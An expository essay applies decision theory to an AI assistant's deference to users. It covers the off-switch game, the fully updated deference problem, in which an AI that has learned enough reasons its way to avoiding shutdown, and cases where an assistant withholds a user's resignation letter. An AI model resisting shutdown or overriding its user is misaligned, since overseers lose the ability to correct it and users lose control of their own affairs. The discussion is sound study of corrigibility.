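Dorst and colleagues turn this into a definition. To defer to someone is to prefer that every decision be made with their credences and your own utilities, which they compare to giving the person power of attorney. An earlier repair of Reflection required only that you adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Ana would then be certain of a, as Maya is on the same supposition, so the rule is satisfied. But it would also be satisfied if the expert in each world gave the truth a credence of only 0.2. Nobody should want an adviser like that to decide anything, because she would lose every even-money bet on the question.

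The condition that does the job is total trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

where E is your own expectation. If Maya learns only that the expert expects her to lose at least $5,000 by leaving early, she should also expect to lose at least $5,000. She may expect to lose more. In the two-world case, learning that the expert's credence in a is at least 0.9 takes her credence to 1, which violates Reflection but satisfies total trust.

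The condition has to cover quantities as well as yes-or-no questions. Dorst and colleagues found a case with three possible worlds in which a person trusts the expert on every yes-or-no question, including conditional ones, but would be wrong to delegate. In their case, an option pays 29 in the first world, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. In every world, the expert expects a positive payoff (6.9, 0.3 or 0.6), so she would accept the option. The person's own credences in the three worlds are 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, which give the option an expected value of −0.26.

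Two equivalences have been proved for cases with finitely many possibilities. You totally trust someone exactly when you would rather delegate every decision to them than make it on your present credences. You totally trust their estimate of a quantity exactly when, on every reasonable measure of accuracy, you expect it to be more accurate than yours, or no less accurate if you are sure the two agree. A measure is reasonable here if people always expect their own estimate to score better than any other particular number. Expecting the other person's estimate to do better on one popular measure, such as squared error, isn't enough for total trust.

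The second equivalence applies to each quantity separately, which matters for an assistant because hardly anyone is an expert on everything. Dorst and colleagues would trust a forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Similarly, an assistant should ask Maya how much she would miss her job if it expects her estimate to be more accurate than its own, and tell her its estimate of her notice period if it expects that to be more accurate than hers. This does not cover changes in her utilities, because total trust combines another person's credences with fixed utilities.

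### The off-switch game

The best-known formal argument for making an AI system ask first comes from work on whether a machine would let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is designed to maximize a person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. The robot can act without consulting her, propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which has a utility of 0.

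Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's coauthors, later gave an example that Neth (2025) works through in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Rob, an AI assistant, could book Alice an expensive hotel. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking has an expected value of 10, the midpoint. If Rob asks, Alice says yes when the value is positive, which has a probability of 0.6, and the value then averages 30. Otherwise she says no and the result is 0. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18. In a second version, Rob is 90% sure she would like the hotel.

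| Possible value to Alice | Chance she says yes | Booking without asking | Asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 0.6 | 10 | 18 |
| −10 to 90 | 0.9 | 40 | 40.5 |

The gain from asking is the chance that Alice says no multiplied by the average loss her refusal prevents. That is 0.4 × 20 = 8 in the first version and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 in the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, asking is never worse than the best alternative, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. They compare the result to Good's theorem on the value of information, since the robot learns from her decision whether the action has positive value.

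All of this depends on her decision tracking her interests. If a switch went off at random, as when lightning strikes, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it connected. For a human who makes mistakes, and a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the gain from waiting:

Δ = σ² × (average responsiveness of her choice to the action's value) − |μ| × (chance that she overrides the robot's best guess)

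The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the human overrode it at random. When the robot is nearly sure what is best and the human is unreliable, the second term is larger, and the robot should not defer. For example, it would be irresponsible to give a toddler a big red off switch in the self-driving car taking them to preschool.

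A designer can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In their simulations, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched its evidence. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more options. For example, an assistant that acts as if it has no idea whether Maya likes coffee will readily defer to her but never get her any coffee.

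### Where the result breaks down

Neth thinks the game rests on assumptions that real AI systems may not satisfy. For instance, it assumes that Rob maximizes expected utility, but designers might prefer a system that gives extra weight to the worst case, or one that uses ranges of probability when it has too little data for exact numbers. An agent following either policy will sometimes reject free information. Exact conditionalization is also computationally intractable, so an AI that understands its own limits will have the doubts about updating that keep Good's theorem from applying.

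Rob might also get the wrong answer because Alice is lying or fooling herself, or because he hears a "no" as a "yes". Suppose the answer is wrong with probability ε in the second version of the hotel case. Asking is then worth 0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5, or 40.5 − 41ε. Once ε exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking. When Rob knows less, asking remains the better choice at higher error rates. In the first version, asking is worth 18 − 26ε and is better than booking without asking until nearly a third of the answers are wrong.

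This seems odd at first because Rob still satisfies the conditions of Good's theorem and so should still welcome information. Neth explains that deferring involves more than learning, since Rob also gives up the option of booking after Alice says no. If Rob could keep that option, listening would never hurt, but it might not help Alice much either. With a 2% error rate, the expected value of booking after she says no is still about 2.8, so Rob would book the hotel anyway. An assistant that treats Maya's answer purely as evidence could likewise go ahead with her letter after she says no.

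Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

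| | Code written for 1.0 | Code written for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (it crashes) |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The user and the assistant do better, averaging (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4, if the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code. Although both are rational and want the same thing, the assistant acts without asking half the time under the best joint policy.

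Giving the person more information can reduce how often the assistant should ask her. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always ask if she can see only the first digit of the version number, but only half the time if she can see the whole number. Allowing the assistant to send her a limited message can also reduce how often it should wait. The average payoff never falls in these cases, so they are alarming only if the payoffs leave out something she cares about, which Garber and colleagues point out may happen.

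The problem in the file example would disappear if the assistant could write "this code is for version 2.0". Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, there is an optimal policy in which it always waits. Maya's assistant can usually do this, since it can describe the bonus clause in a sentence. They also prove that if the user can tell the assistant everything she has observed, there is an optimal policy in which it never waits. So the better Maya is at explaining herself, the less reason this kind of argument gives her assistant to leave the decision to her.

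The original game also has no penalty for asking. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the game to repeated choices, in which an AI learns to ask when the risk is high and to act alone when that is safe. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds a penalty for each question. In one example, a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show that a bracket is failing. For a supervisor who cares about safety, going ahead would be worth −840, and the penalty for asking is 100. The robot doesn't know how much its supervisor cares about safety, but it gives a 0.5 chance that going ahead would be that bad for them. It should ask whenever that chance is above about 0.12, because the chance times 840 then exceeds 100. At 0.5, the expected loss from going ahead is 420, so the robot should ask.

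But the supervisor can't see the bracket. She starts out thinking the probability that something is wrong is 0.3, so she expects the grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. If she treats the question as routine, she will approve it. The robot can predict this, so it doesn't ask, and the shelf falls. If they both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she stops it. For the same reason, an assistant that asks "Are you sure?" before every email will teach Maya to tap "yes" without reading, so it has to ask rarely or give its reason for asking.

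### Fully updated deference

Even if all these problems were solved, an assistant that defers because it is uncertain would have less reason to defer as it learned more. If Rob comes to know Alice well enough to narrow the hotel's value to between 5 and 15, asking adds nothing, and any drawback to asking, however small, is enough to make Rob book without her.

AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Imagine an AI that thinks one of three goals is the right one and believes that its developers know which. When they reach for the off switch, it can conclude that it has been pursuing the wrong goal and let them press it. Or it can keep running, learn all it can by watching people, and then pursue its best estimate of the right goal. The AI may well judge the second option better, since it would end up knowing whatever its developers know and might be more competent.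 An AI that foresees this has a reason to avoid the switch now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem. In their model the human's choice is the robot's only source of information, and they note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it wants to know, and then decide for itself.

Making the AI believe that it can't learn the goal from human behavior doesn't help, because pressing the switch is also human behavior, and the belief would remove the AI's reason to respect it. Leaving some of the uncertainty permanently unresolvable doesn't help either, because the AI would average over the remaining possibilities and pursue the average as if it were a fixed goal. The danger is greatest if the developers have made a mistake in how the AI interprets evidence about what people want. The AI would then become very confident in the wrong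 answer, and it would misinterpret the developers' objections in the same way.

The same logic applies to Maya's assistant, though the stakes are lower. After five more years of reading her email, it might predict her morning answers almost perfectly, and it would then learn almost nothing by asking her. The value of information explains why asking is useful while the assistant is ignorant, but not why the decision is hers. Anyone who thinks the assistant should still ask before resigning from her job on her behalf must therefore appeal to her authority over the decision, which is the main argument for following her current judgment.

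### Maya's letter in numbers

Suppose that a letter the assistant sends is worth +10 if Maya later endorses it and −40 if she regrets it, that a letter it doesn't send is worth 0, and that her answer in the morning will show which it is. Let p be the assistant's credence that she will regret the letter, and let c be the cost of the delay, including the annoyance of the question. The options have these expected values:

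- Sending it now: 10 × (1 − p) − 40 × p
- Refusing to send it at all: 0
- Waiting and then doing what she says: 10 × (1 − p) − c

Waiting is better than sending the letter when 40p is greater than c, because it avoids a loss of 40 if she would regret the letter. It is better than refusing when 10(1 − p) is greater than c, because it secures a gain of 10 if she would endorse the letter. Waiting is therefore the best option when c is less than both amounts.

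| Credence that she will regret it (p) | Send now | Refuse | Wait, before subtracting c | Wait if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.33 | −6.5 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.70 | −25 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.95 | −37.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the assistant's original credence of 0.7 in regret, waiting is the best option if the loss from delay is less than 3. If the assistant then finds the signed job offer and its credence falls to 0.33, waiting becomes more valuable because the letter is now more likely to be worth sending. The advantage of waiting is greatest at 0.2, where sending and refusing are equally good, and shrinks toward either extreme, where the assistant already knows roughly what she will say.

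The same rule explains why an assistant shouldn't ask about everything. If Maya tells it to confirm a dentist's appointment, a mistake might do her 2 units of harm, and the chance that she regrets the message might be 1%. Asking her first is then worth at most 0.02 units, which is less than the trouble of reading the question.

The calculation assumes that her answer is right. Suppose there is a probability ε that what she says at nine differs from what she will go on to endorse, perhaps because she taps "yes" while running for a train. With p at 0.7, waiting is worth 3 − 31ε before the cost of delay. If more than about 10% of her answers are wrong, the numbers favor refusing without asking her. Few people would want an assistant that reasoned this way about their careers. The model produces this result because it counts being overruled by one's own software as costing nothing. A more sensible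 response to unreliable answers is to ask at a better moment and say what is at stake. (Waiting also does less good if the assistant has influenced the answer it is waiting for, which is a separate problem.)

The numbers show that the assistant should recommend waiting at 11:30, but they don't justify holding the letter against Maya's wishes. If she reads the assistant's reasons and still says "now", it should send the letter.

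### When there is no time to ask

In this example, if the loss from delay is greater than 8, the assistant should not wait, however likely it thinks regret is. It has to act on a prediction instead. It should send the letter if its credence in regret is below 0.2 and keep it if its credence is higher.

Suppose the firm that offered Maya a job will withdraw the offer unless she resigns by midnight. She tells her assistant to send the resignation letter, but it asks its question about the bonus, and she falls asleep before seeing the question. Leaving the letter in her drafts no longer keeps both options open, and has the same effect as refusing to send it.

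With a credence of 0.33 that she will regret the letter, the figures above favor keeping it. She is twice as likely to endorse it as to regret it, but a regretted letter would harm her four times as much as an endorsed one would help her. Those figures put the value of an unsent letter at 0, but now she may lose a job she wants if the letter isn't sent. If losing it would be worth −30 to her in the cases where she would have endorsed the letter, then keeping the letter is worth 0.67 × −30, or about −20, while sending it is still worth −6.5, so the assistant should send it. The possible job loss changes the answer without changing the forecast, so the assistant has to estimate her values as well as predict her judgment.

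A defender of current judgment would send the letter without doing this arithmetic, because that was Maya's most recent instruction. Someone who prefers asking can reply that the assistant should have asked sooner. It found the offer and its deadline in her inbox, and it could have asked her that afternoon what to do if it couldn't reach her by midnight.

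## When the later self has forgotten or is impaired

Asking Maya again in the morning makes sense because she will probably know at least as much then as she does at midnight, and think at least as clearly. But sometimes a person can expect her later judgment to be a worse guide than her current judgment, because she may forget something that matters or an illness may change how she thinks.

### A forgotten dinner and a doubtful memory

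The philosopher William Talbott described a case of forgetting in 1991. You are eating spaghetti, and you know that you will eventually forget this meal. You will still remember that you had dinner that evening and that you eat spaghetti about one night in ten, so your credence that you ate spaghetti that evening will be 0.10. By Reflection, your credence should be 0.10 now, even though you can see that you are eating spaghetti.

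Briggs explains that the case violates the first condition of Qualified Reflection, that you are certain your later credences will be the ones you now think your evidence would support. Conditionalizing never discards evidence, so if you conditionalized, you would stay almost sure about the spaghetti whatever else you learned. The other condition, that your later evidence be true, can still hold, since you do eat spaghetti one night in ten. Distorted Reflection gives the sensible answer, that you should ignore your later doubt because it is not evidence about tonight's dinner. If your credence now is 0.99, the expected error D is 0.10 − 0.99 = −0.89, so your credence now, on the supposition that it will later be 0.10, is 0.10 + 0.89 = 0.99.

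In 2003, Frank Arntzenius, who later proposed Desire Reflection, described a traveler who forgets nothing. Monks toss a fair coin to choose your route to Shangri-La. If it lands heads, you go through the mountains. If it lands tails, you go by sea, but your memories of the voyage will be replaced with memories of a mountain journey. The coin lands heads, and on the mountain path you are certain of your route. When you arrive, your memories will be accurate, but you would have the same ones if you had come by sea, so your credence that you came through the mountains will drop to 0.5.

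In Shangri-La you will reason faultlessly and have all your memories, but you will have no way to tell that they are genuine. Briggs finds that the case still has the same structure as the spaghetti case and violates the same condition, because someone who was certain on the path and then conditionalized would still be certain on arrival. D is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so your credence on the path should stay at 1. Arntzenius took examples like this to reveal limits in Reflection and conditionalization together, but *Stopping to Reflect* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2004) disputes this.

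When the later self has forgotten or is impaired, the earlier self is better informed, so the later self should defer to the earlier one's judgment if it can find out what that was. Spohn (2023) proposes a backward-looking counterpart to Reflection for forgetting and other changes for the worse. To use such a principle, a person usually needs some record of what they thought earlier, and an assistant may be keeping that record.

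### Reminding someone and acting on the record

Suppose Maya pays a plumber $400 in cash in March and has her assistant make a note of it. In June he sends an invoice for the same job. She has forgotten the payment and tells the assistant to pay him. Her belief that she owes the money shouldn't make the assistant less confident that she has paid, because she would believe the same thing if she had forgotten. But it should show her the note before doing anything else. Reading the note takes a few seconds and restores the information she had lost, so the assistant no longer has any reason to discount her judgment.

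A reminder also helps the assistant distinguish forgetting from a change of mind. If Maya said in March that she would never again hire the plumber who flooded her kitchen, and in June asks the assistant to book him, she may have forgotten the flood or forgiven him. The assistant can't tell which from the request. If it mentions the flood and she says "I know, book him anyway", it should book him.

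The assistant should be slower to act on a record without asking Maya. The note about the $400 describes a past event, which will stay true, whereas the remark about never hiring the plumber again describes what she wanted in March. If the payment is due to go out while she is on a flight, the assistant can reasonably hold it until she lands, since it has good evidence of a factual mistake and the delay does little harm. Accusing the plumber of fraud would be much harder to undo, and the note does not show whether he sent the second invoice by accident.

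The assistant also shouldn't remind her of everything, because people let some things fade on purpose. If she asks it to invite a friend to dinner, it shouldn't bring up something rude the friend wrote three years ago, unless this is likely to matter to her decision.

The Shangri-La problem arises if Maya doesn't trust the note. Suppose her credence that she has paid is 0.1 before she sees it. If the assistant writes a note like this after 95% of real payments, and mistakenly writes one in 1% of cases where she hasn't paid, her credence should rise to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.009), or about 0.91. If it would have written the same note whether or not she had paid, her credence should stay at 0.1, however vivid the note is. To make its reminders useful, the assistant should therefore keep Maya's own dated message, not only its own summary.

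### Margo's directive

With dementia, a reminder may no longer work. As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture every day and read the pages of a mystery novel in seemingly random order. She could not remember people's names, but he thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo had signed a document years earlier refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia that oral antibiotics would probably cure.

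Dworkin argued that Margo's doctors should follow the document. He distinguished experiential interests from critical interests, which concern living the kind of life one believes to be good. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* compares experiential interests to Bentham's pursuit of pleasure and avoidance of pain. Painting serves Margo's experiential interests. Her critical interests may include not spending the end of her life in a condition she would have hated, and Dworkin thought she still has those interests even though she no longer thinks about them. He knew that withholding antibiotics from a cheerful woman would look cruel, but he thought ignoring her decision would be crueler.

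He also appealed to her autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* uses the term "precedent autonomy" for cases in which others carry out a decision the patient made in anticipation of her current circumstances, rather than guessing what she would have chosen. Precedent autonomy depends on treating the woman who signed and the woman who paints as one person. Dworkin makes that assumption explicit in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), where he describes the demented person's interest in comfort and the competent person's interest in not being a burden as competing interests of the same person.

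Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in 1995 on behalf of the patient as she is now. People who sign such documents may know little about living with dementia, and Margo never had the chance to reconsider after finding out what it was like. Dresser also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives an overall shape. Margo now enjoys her days, can't recall the convictions behind the document, and would lose everything she has if doctors followed it.

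Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts much of Dworkin's framework but disputes his assumption that patients with dementia can no longer generate critical interests, and questions his assumptions about their capacity for autonomy. Jaworska argues that a person can value something without remembering her whole life or planning the rest of it. Valuing is more than wanting, because someone who values painting thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it. A patient who can still value things in this way has present values that others should respect, and may only need help to act on them. This argument doesn't apply to patients who have lost the capacity altogether, so how others should treat a patient's present wishes depends partly on how far the disease has progressed.

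Dworkin argues that Margo's earlier self should prevail because an interest she once had still counts, and no discovery about her present happiness would refute this. His argument doesn't depend on how much she has forgotten, although the spaghetti case may suggest that it does. It also doesn't assume that the earlier Margo knew more. She probably knew less about life with dementia. Dresser's complaint about ignorance does rest on missing information. We can remove that complaint by supposing that Margo signed only after working for ten years in a dementia ward and seeing many contented patients. Dworkin's argument would survive, and so would Dresser's other argument, that Margo's interests have changed. The remaining disagreement is about which interests have authority, and better records can't settle it. Jaworska's view depends on what Margo can still do, which someone could investigate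 by talking to her.

Suppose a lifelong vegetarian tells her assistant to order only vegetarian food, then develops dementia and asks for sausages. Dworkin's reasoning would favor following the original instruction, and Dresser's would favor ordering the sausages. Someone persuaded by Jaworska would want to know whether she still cares about animals when a carer mentions them. If she does, the reminder has worked as it would for anyone. If the reminder means nothing to her and she enjoys the sausages, the only reason to refuse them is a conviction she can no longer share. That seems a weak reason to make her meals less pleasant every day, though people who consider vegetarianism a duty may disagree.

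### Asking in advance for treatment one will refuse

People with bipolar disorder often recover between episodes, so, unlike Margo, they can look back on what others did while they were ill. Some want a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, which asks clinicians to admit or treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. Gloeckler, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *An International Comparison of Psychiatric Advance Directive Policy*, observe that someone writing a psychiatric advance directive may be addressing her future self as well as speaking on her behalf, as she would in an ordinary advance directive.

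The largest study of what patients think about this is *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021). In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a survey to 20,134 people, and 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed it. One question was whether it is a good idea to respect a person's care plan even if she no longer agrees with it during an episode. Among respondents, 77% said definitely or probably yes, 13% were neutral, and 10% said no. The researchers then sorted 565 written explanations by theme, allowing several themes per answer.

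| Reason given | In favor (463 people) | Ambivalent (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Thinking can still be valid during illness | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical benefits, such as getting treatment | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| More autonomy or empowerment | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| Threat to rights, autonomy or self-respect | under 1% | 19% | 40% |
| Practical harms, such as unsuitable treatment | 2% | 22% | 9% |
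| Problems with writing or applying the plan | 14% | 97% | 51% |

Supporters mostly said they couldn't trust their own thinking when ill, and comparatively few mentioned avoiding harm. Several described becoming a different person. Some wrote that they want to die when depressed and are grateful afterward that they did not. Many knew from experience what they were asking for. Among supporters who gave reasons, 36% had been detained involuntarily, compared with 25% of opponents.

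The opponents raised points that can't be answered by citing majority support. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed the right to make bad decisions. Another enjoyed being manic, felt productive while manic, and did more damage when depressed, but expected psychiatrists to insist on treating the mania as well. A third had a controlling family and feared being committed to a plan forever.

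These figures have limitations. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed either this survey or a parallel one for carers, and the respondents who gave reasons were mostly white British, female and well educated. The question began by saying that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. News reports and later papers often cite the 82% support among respondents who gave reasons, but the 77% is more informative because the 82% leaves out most of the neutral respondents, only 31% of whom had a usable written answer. Both figures measure support for an idea, and few of the respondents could have used such a document.

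Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven patients who had a directive, thirteen professionals and a policy expert in the Netherlands, where the law has recognized these directives since 2008. Most thought the directives gave patients more control and allowed earlier treatment. Their worries were largely practical. A crisis can develop within days, while a court takes longer to approve treatment, and in one case the hospital ward learned of a patient's directive only after a week. The researchers recruited participants through clinicians who worked with the directives, so the participants were likely to favor them.

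Academic writers are more divided. King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives* (2023) summarizes an analysis of 50 papers. Writers argued in 76% of the papers that the directives promote autonomy, and in 52% they raised the concern that the directives diminish it, which means many papers made both points. The first point concerns a person's ability to live by her own long-term plans, and the second concerns her freedom to refuse something now.

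### A directive in use

*Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, February 2026) is the first published case report of someone using a self-binding directive in a crisis. "Jessica", a mother of two in her fifties, had been in a psychiatric hospital four times. She was about to start a new job and knew she could lose it if she became manic. In her directive, she described the signs that she was becoming manic, including sleeplessness, heavy spending and inviting strangers into her life, and asked to be admitted to hospital if she became "psychotically manic". She told the researchers that clinicians should follow the directive even if she later rejected it, and described writing it as "me being my own mother".

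When she began to relapse, she still supported the plan. As the mania grew worse, she rejected it as invalid, saying she had been depressed when she wrote it. Her objection was plausible, because the people helping her had stopped the drafting at one point when she was depressed. But they had resumed only after she recovered, and the document contained her note that she was thinking clearly again, along with a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity at the time. The clinicians detained her under the Mental Health Act. In an interview almost a year later, she endorsed the original plan and kept the self-binding part, though she asked that police attend future assessments only if necessary.

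Like the traveler in Shangri-La, Jessica came to doubt an accurate record. Her clinicians could resolve the doubt because the document contained evidence of how she had made it. They could check whether she had been depressed in the relevant weeks without first deciding whether her manic or her well self was the real one.

Stephenson and colleagues connect the case to the "thank you" theory, under which coercion can be justified if a patient who lost capacity regains it and then approves of the coercion. Later approval alone is weak support, since people come to accept many things that others did to them. Jessica's approval is more persuasive because she had asked for the treatment beforehand, for reasons she still held afterward. But one case can't show how often this happens, and the researchers chose hers partly because she had relapsed during the study and was willing to publish her story.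 At least thirteen professionals dealt with her during the crisis, but only two used the document to plan her treatment, both from a team involved in the research project.

An assistant wouldn't have that last problem, because it could keep the document at hand. *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* proposes digital directives for the same reason. Success is harder to define. Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care*, cite reviews in which written statements of patients' preferences reduced detentions by up to 25%. For someone like Jessica, who asked to be admitted early, fewer detentions could mean clinicians were ignoring her request.

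### Who decides that impairment has begun

Suppose that in the spring, while calm, Maya tells her assistant, "If I ask you to send a resignation letter after ten at night, refuse." At 11:30 one night, she asks it to send one. Unlike her general plan to wait for the bonus, this instruction was meant for exactly this disagreement, so the assistant can't treat her request as one she never anticipated.

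But Maya's case differs from Jessica's. Most respondents to the survey by Gergel and colleagues seemed to assume that clinicians would override a patient only after illness had impaired her ability to decide, whereas Maya is angry but can still understand her contract. The evidence about bipolar disorder doesn't support binding people who are merely upset, so the case for refusing her has to rest on her own earlier request and on how little the refusal restricts her. She isn't being sent to a hospital, and she can still send the letter herself from her email. The assistant should not lock her account to stop her.

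Whoever decides when such an instruction applies has a good deal of power over the person who wrote it. In England and Wales, two doctors and an approved mental health professional must agree before someone is detained. In the Netherlands, one patient told van Melle and colleagues that her sister had called the staff to warn them that the patient was becoming ill. The staff answered that they had seen her the day before and nothing was wrong, but within weeks it was clear that the sister was right. Another patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", and she found it hard to say where that ended. Van Melle and colleagues suggest that a trusted person and the treating psychiatrist apply jointly to a judge, who would hear the patient and decide within 24 hours.

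An assistant that constantly checks someone's messages for signs of impairment will make many mistakes. Suppose it recognizes 90% of the evenings when Maya is too upset to decide, and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If she is too upset on 20 evenings out of 1,000, it will flag 18 of those and 49 ordinary ones, so about 73% of its flags will be wrong. If it checks only when she asks to resign late at night, and she is too upset on half of those occasions, about 5% of its flags will be wrong. Maya's instruction avoids misdiagnosis because it depends only on the time, but it also stops her on nights when she is calm.

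People who write these instructions should therefore name signs that someone else can check, as Jessica did, and say who should judge unclear cases. Maya might choose her sister. She should not have to accept the assistant's private impression that she "doesn't sound like herself".

### Whether the instruction can be revoked

Laws on psychiatric directives vary widely. Among the eleven jurisdictions that Gloeckler and colleagues compared, Washington State and the Netherlands can bind patients to consent they gave earlier, while German law binds clinicians to patients' preferences. In Victoria, Australia, directives only guide treatment. Under a law that received Royal Assent in December 2025, clinicians in England and Wales must consider a patient's advance choices but need not follow them, according to King's College London's *Advance Choice Documents Implementation (ACDI)*.

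Maya's instruction could similarly work in several ways.

| When she can cancel it | What happens at 11:30 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| At any time, with immediate effect | She cancels it and the assistant sends the letter | It is only a reminder |
| At any time, with a twelve-hour delay | The assistant holds the letter until late the next morning | She may miss a deadline that night |
| Only before ten at night | The assistant refuses, and she can cancel the next day | It restrains her on calm nights too |
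| Never | The assistant refuses that night and on every later one | She can't correct an instruction she has outgrown |

If she can cancel the instruction the moment she wants to, it fails on the nights she wrote it for. But a permanent instruction would let one past decision override every later one, including those made with better information. Respondents to the survey often worried that a plan would become out of date. The delay seems the best compromise for something like a resignation letter, especially if the instruction expires after a year unless she renews it.

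She could also list exceptions, such as a job offer that expires at midnight. If she says "this time is different", the assistant should give her words alone little weight, since she would probably say so on any such night. An offer letter with tonight's deadline is much better evidence, because it wouldn't exist on an ordinary bad night. The assistant should also check that the instruction came from her. A controlling partner might add "refuse if she asks to book a train" while she is out of the room, and the assistant would then be enforcing his wishes against hers.

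Defenders of current judgment can object that only Maya's latest instruction counts, and that the spring instruction has no more authority than a letter from a stranger. The best answer is that if assistants always obeyed the latest request, people couldn't use them to guard against temptations they know about, and some people clearly want to. A person who agrees to a delay of a few hours, and can end the arrangement the next day, gives up very little to get that help.

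The same answer works badly for dementia. If a person can cancel an instruction only when she is well, Jessica can cancel hers after each episode, but Margo will never be well again and so could never cancel hers. An assistant that holds such an instruction shouldn't enforce it on its own against a contented person who now objects. It should bring the record to the people who care for her and can see what she still values.

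## When the principal's values change

People have children, change careers or lose their faith, and afterward they think as clearly as before but care about different things. Most changes in values are like this and involve no forgetting or illness. An assistant that works for the same person for years will see such changes. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests how well assistants keep track of them. Its simulated users go through life events that change their preferences over months of conversation, and their earlier preferences become tempting wrong answers.

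Suppose Maya's job offer comes from a firm where people work until nine and, as far as she can tell, grow to love it. She now spends most evenings with friends and would hate to give that up. She expects she would care more about winning clients after two years at the firm and would hardly miss the evenings. If she asks her assistant whether to accept, the assistant has to decide how much that later contentment should count.

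### A discovery, a loss or neither

Briggs gives an example in which the right assessment depends on how one describes the change. You have no firm view on whether God exists, and you are considering a doctorate at William James University, where every professor is a voluntarist about belief (roughly, they think people may choose what to believe). You expect that studying there would leave you with a credence of 0.9 that God exists. Reflection implies that your credence conditional on enrolling should already be 0.9, but enrolling is not evidence that God exists.

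Briggs thinks whether you should defer depends on how you expect the university to change you. If you think it would ruin your standards of evidence, Qualified Reflection doesn't apply and you needn't defer. But if you think you have always been bad at noticing more sentimental evidence, and that the professors would teach you to notice it, then you expect to respond properly to true evidence. In that case you should defer, as the small-town scientist should.

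You might also expect the professors to teach you to notice the evidence but to overrate it, or you might not know whether they would help or harm you. Reflection doesn't then require you to match your later belief, but that belief is still some evidence. Say your credence is 0.5 now and that, if you end up at 0.9, good teaching and bad influence are equally likely explanations. If bad influence is no evidence about God either way, your credence now, supposing you end up at 0.9, should be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

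All of this assumes that God either exists or doesn't, so that one belief can be closer to the truth than another. Maya's case may be partly like that. At the new firm, she may discover that she is a gifted negotiator and that using a gift is more satisfying than she had realized. If she knew this tonight, she might already want the job more. Or the hours may eventually leave her too tired to miss her friends, which looks like a loss. But she may also just come to share the tastes of the people she sees every day, without learning anything surprising or suffering any damage. This is value drift, a change in what a person cares about that learning new facts does not explain.

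Someone who believes in a single correct set of values will see every change in a person's values as a move toward it or away from it. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, examines this kind of view and finds it implausibly strong. It would also be of little use to an assistant, which would need to know the correct values to tell whether Maya was moving toward them.

People sometimes want their own values to change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but wishes he felt this way a little less strongly. He knows that if he spends more time with his friend Gail, his preferences will gradually come to match hers. Giang isn't wrong about any fact, and he welcomes the change in advance. Maya doesn't welcome hers, which gives an assistant some reason to treat the two cases differently even if both people would end up content.

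### The Russian who binds his older self

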